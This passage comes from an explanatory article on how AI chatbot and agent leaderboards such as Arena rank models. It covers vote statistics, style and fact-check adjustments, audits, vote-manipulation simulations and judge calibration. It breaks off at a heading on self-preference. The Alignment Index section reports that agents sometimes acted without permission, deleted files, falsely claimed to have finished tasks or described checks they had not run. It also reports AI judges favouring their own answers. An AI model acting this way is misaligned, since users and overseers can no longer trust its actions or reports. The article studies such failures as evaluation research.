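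Voters disagreed less than either figure suggests. If 72% of votes cancel, the more popular model in each pair won about 64% of the votes on average, which is a clear preference. Votes are also expected to cancel when models are close, and Arena deliberately matches models of similar strength. The 52 models form 1,326 pairs, with an average of 67 decisive votes each, and about 90% of those votes would cancel if voters clicked at random. The voters in this dataset therefore had a good deal in common, though the figures can't show whether they shared a preference for accurate answers or for formatting such as bullet points.

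Moondra and colleagues also say that the top 50 models on Arena's website were statistically indistinguishable, because the first led the fiftieth by only 50 points, which they miscalculate as a win rate of at most 53%. On the Elo scale, a 50-point lead implies a win rate of 1/(1 + 10^(−50/400)), or 57%. The paper's conversion table uses e (about 2.718) where the scale requires 10. A 57% win rate is still modest, but a little over 500 decisive votes between the two models would usually be enough to detect it.

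#### Sharper rankings within languages

The researchers then fitted a separate ranking to each group of votes, defined by language, language family, type of task, or a combination of these. Rankings based on language separated the models far more sharply than the global ranking and gave higher probabilities to the answers voters chose. Grouping by task alone made little difference. Some models' ranks changed greatly. Grok 4 was among the top five overall but ranked last of the 52 models for Afro-Asiatic languages, a family that includes Arabic and Hausa.

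Models may well differ in how well they write Arabic or Thai, and a global ranking dominated by other languages would miss this. But small samples could explain much of the extra sharpness in the language rankings. The researchers accepted any group with at least 50 votes, and 50 votes spread over 52 models leave most pairs with none. A model that wins its only two votes looks unbeatable, so the scores spread far apart. The researchers also tested each ranking on the same votes they had used to fit it, which rewards fitting chance results. They compared the language groups with random groups of votes, but this controls for the problem only if the random groups were just as small.

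Their example of Italian creative writing shows how little evidence supported some rankings. Voters had preferred one version of Llama 4 to GPT-4.1 mini, and o3 to an experimental Amazon model. The fit ranked all four models even though nobody had compared a model from the first pair with one from the second.

#### Five rankings for 96% of votes

Moondra and colleagues propose publishing a few rankings instead of one. They count a vote as "covered" by a ranking if that ranking gave the actual winner at least a certain probability, such as 65%. Five rankings together covered over 96% of votes, compared with 21% for the global ranking at the same threshold. They conclude that the vast majority of users fall into one of five "preference clusters".

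The 96% figure doesn't support that conclusion, because a vote counts as covered if any one of the five rankings predicts it correctly. Suppose the five rankings were random orders of the models, each confidently predicting a win for the higher-placed model. Each would be right about half the time, and all five would be wrong on only about 1 vote in 32. Together they would cover about 97% of votes without containing any information about preferences.

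In one case, the method selected five rankings, for Thai, Dutch creativity prompts, Japanese mathematics, Arabic coding and Romanian questions on specialist subjects. An English speaker's vote could count as covered because the Thai ranking happened to place the winning model above the losing one, but the English speaker still wouldn't know which of the five rankings to use.

A fairer test would fit a ranking to some of the votes in a language and check whether it predicts the rest better than the global ranking does. Many languages may not have enough votes for this. Even in French, LMArena's *Text Arena* (2025) had only 51,497 votes for 176 models in December 2025. The leading model had 377 of them, and its rank could have been anywhere from 1 to 23. French speakers may well have different preferences from the average voter, but a French leaderboard based on so few votes would give them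 little help in choosing a model.

### Correcting for style

Arena doesn't publish a plain count of preferences. In August 2024, LMSYS (2024), the group then running the platform, introduced style control, which adjusts for four features of an answer: its length and its numbers of headings, bold phrases and list items. The method adds terms to the Bradley-Terry formula:

log-odds that A wins = (sA − sB) + b1 × (difference in length) + b2 × (difference in headings) + …

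The fit estimates the strengths s and the style effects b together from the votes. If people tend to choose longer answers regardless of which models wrote them, b1 will be positive, and a model that wins because its answers are longer will get a lower strength.

A simplified case has two models and one feature, which records only whose answer is longer. Suppose there are 1,000 votes:

| | Votes | A's wins | A's win rate |
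|---|---|---|---|
| A's answer is longer | 800 | 480 | 60% |
| B's answer is longer | 200 | 100 | 50% |
| All votes | 1,000 | 580 | 58% |

Without style control, A's 58% win rate gives it a lead of 56 Elo points. With style control, let s be A's lead in strength and b the effect of being longer:

s + b = ln(0.60/0.40) = 0.405

s − b = ln(0.50/0.50) = 0

Both s and b come to about 0.203, or 35 Elo points. If both answers were equally long, the fit predicts that A would lead by 35 points, down from 56.

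When LMSYS introduced the adjustment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose in the hard-prompt ranking to tie the latest ChatGPT model for first place, and Llama 3.1 405B rose to third.

Style control removes credit for useful detail as well as for padding. It doesn't adjust for anything outside its formula, such as emotional tone, which Arena later studied separately as "sentiment control". The effect of style can also vary between uses. In August 2025, Arena found that style influenced votes differently when models searched the web, and it went back to an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit for that leaderboard while it investigated.

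### Adding a check on facts

Style control indirectly addresses the worry that an attractive answer can hide a mistake. In July 2026, Arena added an optional ranking that checks for mistakes directly. Software takes a random sample of battles, breaks each answer into separate claims, and keeps those that can be checked on the web, such as "the current US president is 82" but not "the president is doing a good job." AI agents then search for evidence and estimate the probability that each claim is true. Arena adjusts these probabilities using claims it has already fact-checked.

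The answer with the higher average probability wins the factual comparison, and a larger gap counts as a stronger win. If only one answer makes checkable claims, it ties when those claims are true on the whole and loses when they are false. If neither does, the battle does not affect the factual part of the score.

Because the method averages the probabilities that an answer's claims are true, a short answer can beat a more informative one. Suppose one answer makes two claims, each with a 95% probability of being true, and another makes ten, with an average probability of 90%. The first wins, although the second probably contains nine true claims. A model that makes no claims can never lose. Arena acknowledges this and relies on the votes to penalize unhelpful answers.

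By default, the votes make up 75% of the combined score and the fact checks 25%. Suppose voters prefer model A to model B 60% of the time, but A's average result in the factual comparisons is only 40%. The combined result is 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 40%, or 55%, which shrinks A's lead from 70 Elo points to 35. If the fact checks made up 50% of the score, the two models would tie, and if they made up more, B would lead.

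#### Who chooses the weight

Arena chose the 25% weight for the factual adjustment. In *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026), Arena says this is enough to keep inaccurate models from scoring high while still respecting people's preferences. It also describes its fact checks as "very pedantic" and argues that most people would prefer a full answer that is 90% true to a nearly empty one that is entirely true. Users can turn the adjustment on or off but can't change its weight, although Arena's announcement includes charts of how scores change with different weights.

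These are sensible reasons for a weight between 0% and 100%, but not for 25% in particular. The number isn't an estimate of how much voters care about accuracy, and votes couldn't establish one right value for everybody, because someone checking a drug dose should want a much higher weight than someone writing a limerick. Style control involves a similar choice. The votes determine how strongly length affects the result, but Arena decides to remove that effect. A leaderboard with either adjustment combines what voters preferred with the operator's view of what they ought to have preferred, which is reasonable to publish if readers know about it.

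#### What the fact checks found

Arena checked over 2 million claims from about 130,000 text battles and 40,000 search battles. In the text battles, answers averaged five checkable claims, and 87% of the claims were true. Claims about law and government were the least accurate.

Models that voters liked were only slightly more factual than others. As the weight on facts rose, OpenAI's GPT and SpaceXAI's Grok models gained or held steady, while Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini models held steady or fell. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Baidu's Ernie 5.1 fell sharply. The vote totals are therefore a poor guide to which models make the fewest false statements. The fact checks cover only claims with an answer on the web, and would not detect irrelevant true statements or bad advice.

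### Whether voters read the answers

Surge AI criticizes the platform much more harshly. It says that voters skim two answers for a couple of seconds and pick the one that looks more impressive, so developers can climb the leaderboard with long answers, bold headings and emojis. The baker's question comes from one of its examples, a real vote in which the winning answer said that a 9-inch round pan was the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one. The losing answer correctly said that they differed, since the round pan has an area of about 64 square inches and the rectangular one 117. In another vote, the winning answer placed a line from *The Wizard of Oz* in the wrong scene.

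Surge also reviewed 500 votes and disagreed with 52% of them. The company has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells the work of paid annotators. According to Sacra's *Arena as Live Benchmark for Agents*, Surge also sells simulated tasks with automatic scoring to AI laboratories, which are customers of Arena too. This interest doesn't make the examples wrong, but it is a reason to want details of the review. Surge's post doesn't explain how the company picked the votes or whether the reviewers knew which answer had won.

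Without those details, 52% is difficult to interpret. In MultiPref, the two experts judging each item disagreed about half the time when they could declare a tie. If Surge's reviewers had that option too, a rate of 52% needn't mean that voters weren't reading. If they had to pick a winner, 52% is about what coin tosses would produce. The cancellation figures show that the votes as a whole aren't that random. People may be voting consistently for qualities that Surge's reviewers don't value.

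Arena partly answers the criticism by arguing that a chatbot has to communicate well, so rewarding style is a problem mainly when the style hides errors. Style control and the factuality ranking address that problem. Surge's statement that there is "no quality control" is also too strong, since Arena has a filter for anomalous voters. But that filter is designed to catch people who vote arbitrarily, and it would probably miss someone who consistently falls for confident, well-formatted mistakes.

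A regression can remove a bias if analysts can measure its cause, so Surge goes too far in dismissing such corrections as an attempt to get rigorous evaluation out of bad data. Still, votes are only weakly related to factual accuracy, which supports Surge's main point. They are a poor test of whether an answer is true, especially when the voter asked the question because they didn't know the answer.

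### Measuring agents without votes

Side-by-side votes are an awkward way to evaluate agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks with tools such as a web browser or a command line. Few people want to supervise two agents building the same website. In June 2026, Arena launched Agent Arena, in which each user works with one agent and the platform records what happens. In one week, users submitted 160,480 tasks, most often writing code, looking things up and planning.

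Agent Arena assigns a model to each session at random. If users chose their own model, they might give the hardest jobs to an expensive one, which could make it look worse than it is. With random assignment, every model should receive a similar mix of work over many sessions. A model's effect is its average outcome minus the average across all models. For example, if users confirm success on 60% of one model's tasks and the average is 52%, its effect is +8 percentage points. Recent sessions count more than older ones.

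Arena originally calculated this effect for five signals and averaged them:

- **Confirmed success:** whether the user's last click on a task was "approve" or "disapprove".
- **Praise and complaint:** whether the user's messages contained more explicit praise than complaint.
- **Steerability:** whether the agent fixed a mistake after the user corrected it.
- **Bash recovery:** how quickly the agent recovered from a failed command.
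- **Tool hallucination:** whether the agent tried to use a tool that didn't exist.

By mid-August, Arena (2026) had data from 1,793,983 sessions, and Claude Opus 5 had an average effect of +12.19%.

Random assignment makes the models comparable at the start of a session, but it can't ensure that users react in comparable ways. When the work is finished, some users approve it and others just close the window. "Confirmed success" also measures the user's satisfaction rather than the correctness of the work. A user who doesn't run the tests may approve a broken program.

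Two of the signals had a related flaw, which Arena corrected in the autumn. Steerability covered only the moments after a user corrected the agent. Suppose one agent makes ten mistakes in 100 turns and fixes eight, while another makes two and fixes one. The first would score 80% and the second 50%, although the second made fewer mistakes and left fewer unfixed. Since September 30, the score has covered every turn that Arena can judge, so an agent also gets credit for being right the first time. In October, Arena made a similar change to bash recovery. It began counting failures per command and renamed the signal "bash reliability".

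#### The November revision

A larger revision followed on November 18, according to Releasebot's *Arena AI Release Notes* (2026). It added an Agent Arena Index, based on more than 10.9 million sessions, and six narrower indexes for areas such as coding and tool use. Arena renamed confirmed success "task completion" and dropped tool hallucination because the best models now rarely invent tools. It also tied the scale to a fixed group of established models. Under the old method, a model's score could fall when better models joined and raised the average, even if its own behaviour had not changed.

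The way Arena combines the signals still affects which model appears to be ahead, and by how much. In Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) for November 22, Claude Fable 5.2 led Claude Opus 5.5 by 107 points, with both at their highest settings. On task completion alone, Fable 5.2 led Opus 5.5 by only 4 points and came second to Claude Sonnet 5.5, so most of its overall lead must come from the other signals, which are praise, steerability and bash reliability. For a developer who mainly cares about task completion, the three models are nearly equal, but Fable 5.2's median cost per task was $33.11, compared with $8.38 for Sonnet 5.5.

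#### The Alignment Index

Users can't report a problem they haven't noticed. On October 8, 2026, Arena introduced its Alignment Index, which compared how often 27 models acted against users' intentions in 90,000 agent sessions. It covers three kinds of failure: acting without permission, falsely claiming to have finished something, and attributing decisions to users that they didn't make. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 were among the best, but even leading models sometimes deleted files without permission or described checks they hadn't done.

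The first version relied partly on users' objections. In November, Arena switched to AI judges from several companies, which read each sampled session in full, and it now records a failure when most of the judges agree that there was one. Using several companies' models makes sense because Arena found that AI judges choose their own answers 70% more often than people do. After the switch, measured failure rates generally rose, but the order of the models stayed much the same.

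The judges follow written principles. If a user asks whether a newsletter "is scheduled yet" and the agent schedules it, the judges count that as an unauthorised action, because a question isn't an instruction. If a user asks for slides that include everything in their notes and the agent silently omits one of eight points, they count that as a deceptive completion. Some users wouldn't mind the scheduling and might never notice the omission, so the index can catch failures that a vote would miss. But it measures compliance with Arena's rules, and a person who wants an agent to take the initiative might prefer a model that scores lower.

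#### Computer Agent Arena

*Computer Agent Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) kept the pairwise vote to compare agents that operate a computer much as a person would. It gave two anonymous agents the same task on matching cloud computers and asked people which had done better. It collected 2,201 votes on 12 agents, and the tasks included some with vague instructions and some that involved several applications.

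The ranking differed markedly from those of fixed tests, with some agents changing places. Fixed tests cover a narrower range of tasks, and Wang and colleagues found that they missed certain failures, such as losing track of a long job or clicking in slightly the wrong place. The exact order should be read with some caution, though, because each pair of agents received few votes. Twelve agents form 66 pairs, which leaves about 33 votes per pair, and a direct comparison with so few votes can reliably detect a difference only when one agent wins about 78% of the time or more. Combining all the votes in one ranking helps, but agents of similar strength could still trade places by chance.

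Correctness influenced people's votes most. When two agents completed about as much of the task, people preferred the one that interacted better with them and corrected its own mistakes. This is more encouraging than Surge's account of voters, and the type of task may explain some of the difference. A person can see whether an agent has put the right file in the right folder, but the baker would need a ruler or some geometry to find out which answer about the cake pans was true.

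## Audits and stress tests of public rankings

A public ranking can be misleading even when voters are sincere and careful, because developers choose which models to submit, the platform chooses how often to show them, and a few votes can decide the order of nearly equal models. Researchers have audited Arena for these problems and tested how far a dishonest voter or developer could raise a model's rank.

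### Private testing before release

Arena lets developers test unreleased models under codenames. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examines which developers did this and what they gained. The researchers combined records of about 2 million votes, covering 243 models from 42 developers. Arena removes private tests from its public data, so from January to March 2025 they also collected 5,800 comparisons from the site and asked the anonymous models which developer had made them. Models can answer this incorrectly, so the counts of private models are approximate.

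Meta had 27 private models on the main leaderboard in March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4, or 43 counting models that read images. Google had 10. The researchers found none from academic labs. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on Arena, so they had a stake in the findings. They began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models appeared less often than its rivals.

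#### The best of ten equal models

A developer that tests many variants and publishes only the highest score will usually publish one that is too high, even if the variants are equally good. Suppose ten variants each have a true score of 1,400, and Arena measures each with a standard error of 5 points. The measured scores follow a bell curve centered on 1,400. The highest of ten such scores is, on average, 1.54 standard errors above 1,400, so the published score will be too high by an average of about 1.54 × 5, or 7.7, points.

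| Equal variants tested | Average excess of the best, in standard errors | Excess with a standard error of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 2.8 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 7.7 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 10.0 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 11.2 points |

In its reply to the study, Arena put the effect at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which matches the last row. It also argued, correctly, that the error disappears as new votes arrive, but this takes many votes. If a developer picks the best of ten models on 3,000 votes each, and the winner receives another 3,000 after release, its pooled score is still 3.9 points too high. After 27,000 new votes, it is 0.8 points too high.

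Singh and colleagues describe a much larger effect but give two inconsistent figures for it. In their summary of findings, they write that testing 10 variants adds about 100 points, but in the main text they write that testing 20 adds about 50. Both figures come from a simulation, and Arena fairly objects that the researchers chose its spread of scores arbitrarily. Gaining 100 points from 10 variants would require a standard deviation of about 65 points between them, while gaining 50 from 20 would require about 27.

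When variants differ in quality, most of the gain from choosing the top scorer is real. If their true scores have a standard deviation of 10 points and the standard error is still 5, the top scorer of ten will score about 17 points above the average variant. Roughly 14 of those points reflect a better model and 3 reflect luck. Arena therefore has a good case that private testing helps developers find their best model, at least if "best" means the one Arena's voters prefer. A rival that tested only one variant still misses those 14 points, however.

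The researchers also tried this on the live site. They submitted two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B, which scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. Arena replied that the confidence intervals overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. That is correct, but a developer who can keep the higher of two noisy scores still benefits. With intervals this wide, the higher score would be about 6 points too high on average. Two different versions of Aya-Vision-32B scored 1,097 and 1,059, a gap only slightly larger than chance would explain.

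After the study by Singh and colleagues, LMArena began marking scores as provisional for models whose developers had tested more than 10 variants in parallel, until the model received 2,000 fresh votes. Singh and colleagues had asked for a limit of perhaps three variants at a time and for permanent publication of every variant's score, but LMArena promised neither in its reply.

### Access to tests and data

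Singh and colleagues call private testing an "unstated policy" that favoured a few developers. Arena replied that its rules had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could test as many variants as the site had room for. Arena had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in early 2025, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI. Its *Celebrating Community Impact* counts more than 300 such tests in all.

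Under LMSYS's March 2024 policy, the public leaderboard would list only models that other people could use. But Arena promised in its reply that a future version would "explicitly state" that everyone may test multiple variants, which suggests that the existing policy didn't. It is still disputed whether smaller labs knew about the option. The absence of academic models is consistent with nobody having told them, but academic labs also have fewer variants to test.

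Arena's choice of which models to show also matters because developers who serve their own models receive the prompts that voters type. A single model from Google or OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of comparisons on its busiest day, while the peak for Reka, a small company, was 3.3%. Arena says it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to give users a better experience. This policy explains the gap, but developers who serve those models still receive more prompts.

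The two sides also disagree about how much of the data goes to open models, whose weights anyone can download. Arena said the researchers put the share at 8.8% when the true figure was 40.9%. Most of the difference comes from which models are counted as open. Singh and colleagues give 8.9% for "fully open-source" models and another 29.7% for "open-weight" ones such as Llama, for a total of 38.6%, which is close to Arena's figure.

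To measure how much training on Arena data helps a model, the researchers trained three copies of a small Cohere model that differed only in how much of their training data came from Arena. They then had GPT-4o judge each copy's answers against those of Llama 3.1 8B on Arena-Hard, a fixed set of 500 difficult Arena prompts.

| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on Arena-Hard | Score on MMLU |
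|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The rise from 23.5% to 49.9% is the "112%" gain in the paper's abstract. Arena objected that the test involved no human votes, so it can't show a gain of that size on the leaderboard. The objection is valid, but the experiment still makes some advantage likely. In addition, 7.3% of the prompts that voters submitted in December 2024 reappeared word for word in January. Singh and colleagues have no direct evidence that any developer trained on this data to climb the leaderboard, although they think it likely.

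Arena conceded most on retired models, agreeing to mark them clearly. The researchers found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing, while the site's code listed only 47 as retired. Retiring models can distort a ranking when the mix of prompts changes. Non-English prompts rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025, so a model that was strong in Russian but left early got little credit for that strength.

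### Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025, a version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick took second place on Arena, behind Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts* reports that this version was optimised for conversation and was not the model Meta had released. Meta had called it "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", and heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the rules didn't specifically forbid customised versions. But readers weren't told that the ranked model was different from the one they could download.

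LMArena published more than 2,000 of the model's comparisons. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), the model's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. The standard version later ranked 32nd. LMArena said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that Meta "should have made it clearer" that the model was customised to optimise for human preference, and promised to update its own policies.

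The 30-place gap is a different problem from the luck in the best-of-ten example. Voters preferred the experimental model's answers, so its ranking was accurate and new votes would have confirmed its score, but nobody could use that model.

Arena's policy, as updated in April (Arena, 2026), requires a developer to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it intends to release. Arena removes the model if the two differ, or if the public can't use it within two weeks of the score's release. These rules would have caught Maverick, but they wouldn't stop a developer from releasing a model tuned to please voters.

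### How few votes can change first place

A ranking can be fragile even when everyone involved acts in good faith. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the top model. Checking every set would take far too long, so they estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes, and refitted the Bradley-Terry model to confirm the result. In a dataset of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes, removing just two (0.003%) changed the top model.

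Both votes were surprising defeats for GPT-4-0125-preview. One voter had asked how to package Python code, and another had wanted ideas for C++ projects to put on a student's CV. Both preferred the answer of a much weaker model. Without these two votes, GPT-4-0125-preview overtook GPT-4-1106-preview. (The paper names the original leader inconsistently, but removing a model's defeats can only raise it.)

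Surprising results have the most influence on a model's score because the fit depends on the difference between each result and the expected one. A model that loses when it had a 95% chance of winning falls 0.95 wins short of expectations. If that model has 1,000 votes and wins about 80% of them, removing the loss raises its score by about 1 point. Removing two such losses could therefore change the order of two models only if they were already within a couple of points of each other.

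#### Worst case and sampling error

A confidence interval estimates how much a ranking might vary if a different random set of people had voted. Huang and colleagues instead keep the same votes and test how much the ranking changes when they remove the votes that affect it most. A ranking can be stable under one test but not the other.

Suppose model A wins 502,000 of 1,000,000 votes against model B. The standard error is 0.05 percentage points, so A's win rate is four standard errors above an even split, and chance is very unlikely to explain it. Yet removing 4,001 of A's wins, or 0.4% of the votes, puts B ahead. In general, if A's win rate is 1/2 + δ, removing a share 2δ of the votes erases its lead. Collecting more votes shrinks the standard error but doesn't change this share. A tiny percentage in the worst-case test therefore just means that the two models are almost tied.

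The researchers also removed 1% of the Chatbot Arena votes at random. The top model changed in 23 of 100 trials, which would be unlikely if it had a clear lead. After they took the second-placed model out of the data, they had to remove 38 votes to change first place. When they ranked models by confidence intervals, which allows several models to share first place, they had to remove 29 votes to change the group at the top.

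The 0.003% figure also sounds more alarming than it should, because most of the 57,477 votes did not involve the top two models. The dataset has 64 models, so each appears in about 1,800 votes on average, and two votes are roughly 0.1% of that. A ranking of NBA teams was similarly fragile, with the top team changing after 17 of 109,892 games were removed.

#### MT-Bench and other datasets

On MT-Bench, changing the top model required removing 92 of the 3,355 votes (2.74%). Huang and colleagues suggest that expert annotators and carefully written questions may explain why the top spot was this secure. The experts can't be the whole explanation, because first place was also fairly secure when an AI judge replaced them, with 1.67% of votes having to be removed to change it. A simpler explanation is that MT-Bench compares only six models, and GPT-4 was well ahead of the others.

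*A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) extends the test to adding and reversing votes. Reversing a vote moves a win from one model to the other, so changing the leader usually requires fewer reversals than removals.

| Dataset | Votes | Removals (Huang and colleagues) | Removals (Oyarhoseini and colleagues) | Reversals (Oyarhoseini and colleagues) |
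|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 57,477 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Vision Arena | about 29,850 | 28 | 50 | 25 |
| WebDev Arena | 10,501 | 18 | 179 | 12 |
| MT-Bench | 3,355 | 92 | 92 | 46 |

Neither method searches every combination, so each number is only an upper limit on how many changes are needed. That limit can be far above the true minimum. For WebDev Arena, which compares models at building websites, the newer method needed ten times as many removals as the older one.

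MT-Bench's ranking is stable mostly at first place. Oyarhoseini and colleagues swapped its second and third models by removing 13 votes (0.39%) or reversing 7 (0.21%). In a stricter test, the lower-ranked model had to finish far enough ahead that the two models' confidence intervals no longer overlapped. This took 13 times as many changes on average across the datasets. At one ranking boundary in the Chatbot Arena data, the number of removals needed rose from 2 to 19.

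Removing a model can change a ranking more than removing a few votes. Deleting the most influential model from the Chatbot Arena data, along with 6.2% of the votes, changed the positions of 28 other models, one of them by 10 places. Arena's decisions about which models to retire could therefore affect the ranking more than any individual voter does.

### Deliberate manipulation

In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) used a public dataset of just over 100,000 Arena votes on 55 models to simulate how a dishonest developer could manipulate the rankings. The tactics they considered were voting dishonestly, voting honestly but asking only questions that suit one model, and entering extra models that hurt a rival's model more than the developer's own. These tactics work because a Bradley-Terry fit behaves like a Borda count, in which the order of two models also depends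 on their results against other models.

| Manipulation | Limit in the simulation | Largest rise |
|---|---|---|
| Dishonest votes | 10,000 extra votes | 20 places |
| Favourable prompts | 10,000 extra votes | 15 places |
| Extra models | 10 copies of one model | 15 places |
| Extra models and favourable prompts | Both of the above | 45 places |

These are the most extreme cases. Adding models usually raised the target by one to seven places, and only nine models rose more than ten places in the combined test. But many models could rise two or three places with fewer than 2,000 dishonest votes.

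The simulation's main results are based on three assumptions that favour the manipulator: dishonest voters know which models they are judging, copied models perform exactly like the originals, and the platform filters nothing out. The first assumption is partly realistic. In separate tests, the researchers identified open-weight models with over 80% precision, but proprietary ones with only about 40–50%. For ethical reasons, they didn't try any of this on a live leaderboard.

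A change in rank can also exaggerate a change in score. The models that were easiest to move tended to sit just below a cluster of close rivals. On Arena's text leaderboard in November 2026, only 34 points separated first place from fifteenth, so a modest gain in score could move a model up 14 places.

#### Whether the results carry over to larger leaderboards

Fleisig and colleagues found that the number of dishonest votes needed grows roughly in proportion to the size of the dataset. The November text leaderboard had 9.2 million votes, about 92 times as many as their dataset. At that rate, a small rise would take about 185,000 dishonest votes instead of 2,000, and a large one would take more than 900,000 instead of 10,000. Few people could cast that many without Arena noticing.

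However, the risk for a particular model depends mostly on how many votes that model has, so the total is a poor guide to it. If a model wins half its votes against equally strong opponents, adding forged wins equal to 5% of its votes raises its score by about 17 points. That takes 50 forged wins for a new model with 1,000 votes, but more than 2,100 for an average model on the November leaderboard, which has around 43,000 votes. New models and small leaderboards, such as those for a single language, are therefore much easier targets than the established leaders.

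### Defences

Arena already detects bots, limits votes from each internet address and filters out anomalous voters. Fleisig and colleagues suggest requiring people to log in and looking for accounts whose votes nearly always help the same model, since an honest person's votes on unrelated pairs should help it about as often as they hurt it. They also suggest preventing people from viewing many comparisons and voting only on the ones useful to them. These checks make it harder for one person to do much damage, but they are weaker against a group that shares the work, and they can't catch someone who votes honestly on carefully chosen prompts.

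Limiting how many similar models a developer can submit at once would make it harder to flood the ranking with copies and would reduce the advantage of testing 27 variants. But it would be hard to decide when two models are too similar, since developers often release several closely related models for good reasons.

Another defence changes how the platform adds up votes. Fleisig and colleagues tested a harmonic rule, which gives wins by the top model full weight, the second half weight, the third a third, and so on. Under this rule, the largest gain from extra models fell from 15 places to 8, but the average gain rose slightly, from 2.74 to 2.81. The rule may also favour models that are already ahead. If the top two models split their votes evenly, the leader's wins would count double, equivalent to a lead of 120 Elo points in a direct comparison. Fleisig and colleagues also tested milder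 mixtures of this rule and the ordinary one.

The platform could counter favourable prompts by sorting prompts into groups, such as languages, and giving each group equal weight. Asking thousands of questions in Hungarian would then not increase Hungarian's weight in the ranking. But each vote in a small group would have more influence, so a few dishonest votes in Hungarian could do more harm. The ranking would also stop reflecting what people usually ask.

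#### Certificates for forged votes

A platform can report how many forged votes would be needed to undermine a result, even though it can't know how many it has missed. *Certified Corruption Budgets* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) proposes publishing a statement such as "A leads B, unless more than 126 of these votes are forged."

They calculate the number with an imaginary gambler who starts with $1 and bets on A at every vote. In a simple version, the gambler's money grows by 10% when A wins and shrinks by 10% when B wins. If the models are equally good, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20. A forged win can multiply the money by no more than 1.1, so the certificate counts how many times the final sum can be divided by 1.1 before it falls below $20:

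forged votes tolerated = ln(final sum / 20) / ln(1.1), rounded down

If A wins 600 of 1,000 votes, the gambler ends up with 1.1^600 × 0.9^400 dollars, or about $3.4 million, and the certificate covers 126 forged votes. That is fewer than the 200 forged wins needed to create the whole lead, because the certificate also allows for chance. If an attacker can change existing votes, each change turns a 10% loss into a 10% gain, and the certificate covers only 60 changed votes. If A wins just 510 of the 1,000 votes, the gambler ends up with less than $1 and there is no certificate.

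The full method runs 14 gamblers with different bet sizes. Its guarantee holds however often people check the leaderboard, even if attackers watch the certificates and add all their forged votes at once. Khosravi and Huo applied it to 1.8 million Arena votes from April 2023 to August 2024. Of the four pairs of models they followed over time, the clearly separated pairs could withstand about 1,300 to 2,000 forged votes, while the most evenly matched pair could withstand only about 200. When they made claims about all pairs at once, they couldn't certify any order between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They also replayed attacks on pairs whose true order they had set. With 400 forged votes, ordinary confidence intervals supported the wrong order every time, while the certificates did so about 1% of the time.

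The same calculation can account for private testing. If A is the best of 27 variants, the gambler must reach 27 times as much money, so the result can withstand about 35 fewer forged votes. In the example above, the certificate would fall from 126 to 91. The platform would have to know the number of variants in advance, which is a reason to make developers register them.

Each certificate uses only votes between the two models it compares, so adding copies of other models can't affect it. But this also means the method can't use indirect comparisons, as a Bradley-Terry fit does. The 427 models on the November leaderboard form 90,951 pairs, with an average of about 100 votes per pair. Winning 60 of 100 votes against B would not be enough to certify that A was better, even without allowing for forged votes.

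## Using human labels to calibrate automatic judges

Comparing every pair of 20 models on 500 prompts takes 95,000 comparisons. At 1.9 minutes each, the median for the lawyers in Yang and colleagues' study, that is about 3,000 hours of work, and a developer may want to repeat it for every new version of a model. Developers therefore leave most routine comparisons to automatic judges. Some of these are general-purpose chat models with instructions for judging, and others are reward models.

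Developers still need human labels to check whether a judge's choices match people's on a particular task, to correct the results when they don't, and to notice when people's preferences change. An AI model that imitates people can't supply these labels. *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues, 2025) combined the scores of ten judges and explained 58% of the variation in a set of preference scores, compared with 50% for a simple average. But the preference scores came from an AI model playing 14 characters, including a child, a professor and a CEO. The experiment therefore shows that some AI scores can predict others, but not whether either set matches what people want.

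### Comparing a judge with people

The test items should be a random sample from the judge's intended use. A company that wants a judge for its customer-service assistant should test it on its own customers' questions, answered by models it might deploy. Good results on other questions are weak evidence that the judge will work on these. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) reports that one judge's scores correlated with people's at 0.59 on factual questions but only 0.03 on mathematics.

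Several people should then judge each item independently and without seeing the automatic judge's verdict. Three labels per item are enough for the tests described below, and five, as in UPHELD, give a better idea of how divided people are. The choice of people also matters, since the automatic judges in Jha's study agreed slightly more with crowd workers than with experts.

#### Position bias

Swapping the order of the answers reversed 24% to 45% of the verdicts in Jha's study, so evaluators should show the judge every pair in both orders. They can instead randomise the order for human annotators, who might remember a pair.

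If the judge picks answer A whether it appears first or second, A wins. If the verdict changes with the order, evaluators usually record a tie. This stops a general preference for the first answer from favouring either model, but it doesn't show which answer was better.

Dropping the unstable items would make the judge look better than it is. Suppose that when the two responses are swapped, its verdict stays the same on 70% of items, where it agrees with people 75% of the time, and changes on the other 30%. If the evaluator reports only the stable items, the reported agreement is 75%. In use, with each pair shown once in random order, the judge would agree with people half the time on the unstable items, so its overall agreement would be 0.7 × 75% + 0.3 × 50%, or 67.5%.

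#### Self-preference

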